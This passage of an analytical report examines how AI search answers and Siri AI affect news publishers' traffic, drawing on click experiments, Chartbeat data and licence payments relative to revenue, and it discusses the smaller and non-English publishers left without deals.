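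Denmark's experience suggests that even broad joint bargaining may achieve little when the buyer won't negotiate. Almost the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, bargains through one organization, DPCMO. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the short extracts they show, though it still disagrees with Google about the price. Neither DPCMO nor any individual Danish news organization has a deal with OpenAI. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish journalism but won't pay for it. In February 2026 DPCMO announced that it was suing OpenAI.

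## Do the payments make up for lost readers, and who is left out?

For three large publishers with public accounts, the AI licence payments that reporters have uncovered come to roughly 1% of revenue. That could make up for the income lost from a modest drop in visits, but publishers don't disclose what their lost visits were worth. Many smaller publishers have no AI licence, and they have lost the largest share of their search visitors.

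Almost all the evidence on lost visits concerns Google's AI Overviews. Very little is known about how assistants such as Siri AI affect publishers' traffic.

### How AI Overviews affect clicks

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized experiment that Agarwal and Sen (2026) describe in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a Chrome extension on their computers and let the researchers track their searches for two weeks early this year. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

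When a search triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it clicked through to other sites 0.37 times on average, compared with 0.62 times for people whose extension hid it. That is a drop of 39.8%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, which summarizes the June revision of the paper. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the extension itself doesn't seem to have changed behaviour. Overviews that appeared lower on the page had no measurable effect.

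The 39.8% applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which made up 41% of the total. Losing 0.25 clicks on each of those searches averages out to a loss of about 0.10 clicks per search overall. The group that saw Google as usual averaged 0.53 clicks across all its searches, so without Overviews it would have averaged about 0.63. The overall loss was therefore about 16%.

An older and less conclusive study, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, used the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

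The summaries probably didn't cause the whole difference. Google shows them more often for questions, and someone who asks when the clocks change may not have clicked on a link even without a summary. Pew also repeated the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page from the one it recorded.

Wikipedia seems to have lost much less. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. After Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, the English articles lost about 5% of their search visits relative to the German and French versions.

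That result is closer to the experiment's than it looks, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits would have fallen by 12–14%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since Google also introduced Overviews in other countries during 2024. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) still cites an earlier estimate from the same study, which put Wikipedia's loss at 15%.

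News sites may be less exposed than other sites, because Google limits AI Overviews on sensitive and fast-changing subjects. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, and only 13.7% produced an Overview. The rate was much lower for politics.

Some industry estimates are higher because they cover only top-ranked pages. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, put the loss of clicks for these pages at 34.5% in 2025 and 58% in 2026. The experiment also found the largest loss at the top result, so a figure for that position overstates the loss for the average page. Ahrefs also didn't randomize who saw an Overview, so other changes may account for part of the loss it measured.

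| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks on searches with an AI Overview, with and without it | Down 39.8% |
| The same experiment, by the calculation above | Clicks on all searches | Down about 16% |
| Pew Research Center | Visits in which people clicked on an ordinary result | 8% with a summary, 15% without |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | Search visits to English Wikipedia | Down about 5% |
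| Ahrefs | Clicks on top-ranked pages | Down 34.5%, later 58% |

### What has happened to publishers' traffic

Publishers have lost more search traffic than one would expect from the experiment. Chartbeat sells audience-measurement software to thousands of sites, and its *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) found that pageviews from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. The annual decline had reached 40% by September (Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*). Ziff Davis, the owner of PCMag, has disclosed a drop of about 37% in unpaid visits from Google (Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

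AI Overviews can't explain all of the decline in traffic. Some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching Google, which an experiment on Google's results page can't detect. Traffic also changes when Google adjusts how it ranks sites, and people read more news in election years. Zhao and Berman found that direct visits to news sites, which AI Overviews can't have intercepted, were falling too. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but two of those three years came before AI Overviews.

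Total traffic has held up much better than search traffic. Weekly pageviews across Chartbeat's network averaged 7.19 billion in 2025, down 6% from 2024, when many countries held national elections. Rijo (2026) reports in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* that search's share of North American pageviews fell from 21% to 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while total traffic across the network stayed steady.

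Southern (2026) warns in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a smaller search share doesn't by itself prove that search sent fewer people, since other sources could have grown. But if North American traffic was as steady as the network's, pageviews from search fell by about 43% there.

Steady pageviews can also hide a loss of readers. Clicks from one page of a site to another rose from about 38% of news sites' pageviews in 2024 to about 41% by the end of 2025, so publishers are partly keeping pageviews up by getting each visitor to open more pages. Visits to top US news sites were about 30% lower in August 2026 than in November 2024, according to data in Flynn and Fischer (2026), *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*. That comparison exaggerates the decline because it starts in the month of a presidential election.

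Executives disagree about how much further search traffic will fall. The 280 media leaders surveyed by the Reuters Institute expected search referrals to drop by another 43% over three years, the University of Oxford reports. But many newspaper executives in a more recent poll thought the worst of the decline in Google traffic was over, according to The Lenfest Institute's *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026).

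### Google's objection

Google disputes that its AI features have caused a large loss of traffic. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the user doesn't quickly go back (Reid (2025), *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*). Google said Pew's study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to Search Engine Journal.

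Some independent data supported Google at the time. Chartbeat figures for 565 American and British news sites showed that search's share of their traffic had been stable up to mid-2025, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reported. But those figures included Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that isn't really search. The steepest declines came later, so Reid's statement may have been accurate when she made it but may now be out of date.

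Reid's claim was also about the whole web. She wrote that people were moving towards forums, videos and podcasts, so Google could send as many clicks as before while news sites got fewer. She didn't publish figures showing how many clicks went to news sites.

The claim about quality has less support. Reid has since argued that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, grabs a fact and leaves (Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). If so, the remaining clicks in the experiment should have been better. But people who saw AI Overviews returned to the results page about as often as people who didn't. They also left within ten seconds about as often and stayed on the site about as much.

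### Siri AI and the links it gave on announcement day

No one seems to have published a measurement of Siri AI's effect on publishers, and the search figures are a poor substitute. A publisher may lose a click when someone asks Siri AI a question instead of searching Google, but it loses nothing if the person wouldn't otherwise have looked up the answer. If the person would otherwise have opened a newspaper's app, the publisher loses a regular reader, who is probably worth much more than a visitor from search.

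The closest comparison is the experiment's third group, whose searches the extension sent to Google's AI Mode. Those who stayed in the group clicked 0.36 times per search, against 0.53 for people using ordinary Google, but the difference is only suggestive because many people dropped out or found ways around the extension. Publishers' pageviews from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but all chatbots together still accounted for less than 1% of pageviews in Chartbeat's network.

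Apple's promise of links therefore matters a good deal to publishers. These are the full results of Scire's test on 30 November:

| What she asked for | What the answer covered | Where the links led |
|---|---|---|
| The day's top news | The end of the hurricane season, an Amazon conference, failed coalition talks in Israel, Nvidia export controls, and a reported visit to China by Kim Jong Un | A USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News; a roundup by DailyAI |
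| The weekend's news | The seizure of a bank, Iranian threats to US data centres, and Spain's shift to the right | No links for these three stories; an article in The Profiler about a UN conference, and a press release about supply chains |
| News around Boston | Local news | The homepages of The Boston Globe and the local CBS and NBC stations |

Only one link was for a partner's article, and it would have taken readers to Yahoo's site. The Boston links went to the right kind of source, but readers would still have had to find the story on the homepage.

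Three questions are too few to show how often the links fail. Finding out would take several hundred, asked over several weeks in different places and languages.

### How large licence income is compared with revenue

The reported payments are a similar share of revenue at three large publishers. The percentages for News Corp and People Inc. are approximate because they use revenue the companies reported for earlier years.

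| Company | Reported AI licence income | Revenue | Income ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times Company | $5–6.25 million a quarter, from Amazon | $768.5 million, third quarter of 2026 | 0.7–0.8% |
| News Corp | Up to $100 million a year, from OpenAI and Meta | About $8.5 billion, year to June 2025 | Up to 1.2% |
| People Inc. | At least $16 million a year, from OpenAI | About $1.8 billion, 2024 | At least 0.9% |

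These percentages leave out contracts whose prices aren't public, such as People Inc.'s deals with Meta and Apple. News Corp's figure also includes OpenAI credits, which aren't cash. But close to half of News Corp's revenue comes from books and property websites, so the payments could be a little over 2% of the revenue from its news businesses.

Licence money also adds more to profit than its share of revenue suggests, because it brings few extra costs. The New York Times Company made an adjusted operating profit of $149.6 million in the third quarter, according to Press.pl's *"The New York Times" w III kwartale zyskał ok. 420 tys. subskrybentów*. If Amazon's payment were almost all profit, it would account for 3–4% of that figure.

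The New York Times's main business is growing by far more than Amazon pays it. Its quarterly revenue was about $68 million higher than a year earlier, roughly three times Amazon's annual payment. It also added 420,000 digital subscribers in the quarter, Katz (2026) reported in *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*. A newspaper with so many subscribers can withstand losing some visitors from search.

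People Inc. depends more on advertising, and lost search traffic had already hurt its digital ad revenue by the third quarter of 2025, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. Licensing now matters much more to it than the table suggests. Its $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be about 12% of its roughly $430 million in revenue a year earlier, but some of that licensing money comes from Apple News rather than AI.

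None of these companies has disclosed how much revenue it lost because of AI answers. A payment worth 1% of revenue would more than cover a 0.5% loss, but not a 10% loss.

### What payment would replace a loss of visits?

A publisher can work this out from its own records:

Payment needed = lost visits × (advertising income per visit + chance that a visitor subscribes × value of a subscriber)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A newspaper gets 40 million visits a year from search and loses 20% of them, or 8 million, to AI answers. The average visitor opens two pages, and each page earns 1.5 cents from advertising, so the newspaper loses 3 cents a visit, or $240,000 a year. One visitor in 2,000 would have become a subscriber, worth $150 after costs, so it loses another 7.5 cents a visit, or $600,000 a year. The newspaper therefore needs $840,000 a year in payments to be no worse off.

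Most of that sum comes from subscriptions, so the amount needed depends heavily on who has stopped visiting. If most of the lost visitors were checking a quick fact, perhaps only one in 10,000 would have subscribed, and the newspaper needs $360,000 to make up for them. If the original subscription rate holds but the newspaper loses 40% of its search visits instead of 20%, it needs $1.68 million.

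In the earlier example of a payment pool, each use of an article earned 2 cents. At that rate, the newspaper would need 42 million uses a year to earn $840,000, or about five uses for every lost visit. That is possible because an assistant can use an article to answer people who would never have visited the newspaper's site.

Agarwal and Sen argue that some losses are hard to replace with money. Visits help a publisher become better known, learn what readers like and build a direct relationship with them. A publisher that swaps readers for licence fees may also come to depend on the company that pays, and so be in a weak position when the contract ends.

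Apple's payment should be compared with the visits the newspaper loses to Siri AI, not with everything it has lost to AI. The newspaper will keep losing visits to Google's AI Overviews whether or not it signs with Apple.

### Publishers and writers without deals

Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Search referrals fell 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day, 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for sites with more than 100,000, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Axios says these changes took place over two years, while Chartbeat's chart labels them as year-on-year.

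Small sites are also the least likely to get paid. Suppose a small site had 5,000 pageviews a day, 40% of them from search, and lost 60% of those search pageviews. It would lose about 438,000 pageviews a year, worth around $6,600 at the advertising rate in the invented example. A lawyer could easily charge more than that to negotiate a licence. Google's pilot for smaller websites avoids this problem by not requiring a negotiated contract, but it has only about 100 participants.

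Even among larger organizations, few expect substantial revenue from AI companies soon. In the Reuters Institute's survey, at most 20% of media leaders expected it in 2026.

Apple's deal with USA TODAY Co. reportedly includes more than 200 local newsrooms, and Apple has promised to add regional publishers. But the local titles Apple names all belong to USA TODAY Co. An independent paper that covers the same county as one of them may get nothing, and no one outside Apple knows when it will add more partners or whether they will include independents.

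Publishers in languages other than English are even less represented in the programme so far. Of the 21 named partners, only The Chosun Daily publishes mainly in another language. Google's News AI pilot is more international. If someone asks Siri AI in Spanish about an election in Mexico, it could take the answer from Mexican newspapers that Apple doesn't pay, or translate a report from a partner such as AP. Either way, a Mexican newspaper could lose a reader.

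Search's share of pageviews also fell in those markets in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from 33% to 25% in Southern Europe and from 27% to 23% in Latin America, according to Rijo.

Reporting on Apple's deals doesn't show whether freelance writers will get any of the money. That probably depends on their contracts. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *New York Times v. Tasini*, that publishers had infringed freelancers' copyright by putting their articles into electronic databases without permission. Since then, publishers have often asked freelancers for much broader rights. A writer who has sold all rights to an article may have no claim to income from licensing it, while one who kept the AI rights could object if a publisher licensed the article anyway. If Apple reports its use of each article separately, publishers could at least calculate a freelancer's share.

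### Could paid sources crowd out the rest?

Publishers without contracts could lose readers as well as miss out on the money if AI assistants favour the publishers they have deals with. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* warns that such deals could reduce media diversity by squeezing out publishers that don't have one. PPC Land makes a similar criticism of Google's News AI pilot, calling it a two-tier system.

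An AI company could have good reasons to favour its partners, since their feeds are faster and carry less legal risk. A fixed price for each use would give the company a reason to use their work less, but a pool that Apple always pays out in full wouldn't.

The little evidence so far doesn't suggest that Apple's partners are crowding out other outlets in Siri AI. In Scire's test, Siri AI linked mostly to outlets that aren't on Apple's list of partners. But Apple had only just announced the programme, and most of the partners' reporting may not have been available to Siri AI yet.

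Smaller sites' heavier losses of search traffic aren't good evidence of crowding out either. They could have lost more because fewer people know their names and go to them directly, which is how Chartbeat explains the gap. A better test would be to ask an assistant the same questions before and after a publisher signs, and count how often it uses that publisher and its unpaid rivals. No one seems to have published such a test for Siri AI, and the best time to start one was before 30 November.

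Publishers without deals could fall behind even if the assistant treats every source equally. If two newspapers lose the same number of readers and only one gets licence money, that one can keep more reporters. After a few years it may have the better coverage, and an assistant that picks the best source would choose it more often.
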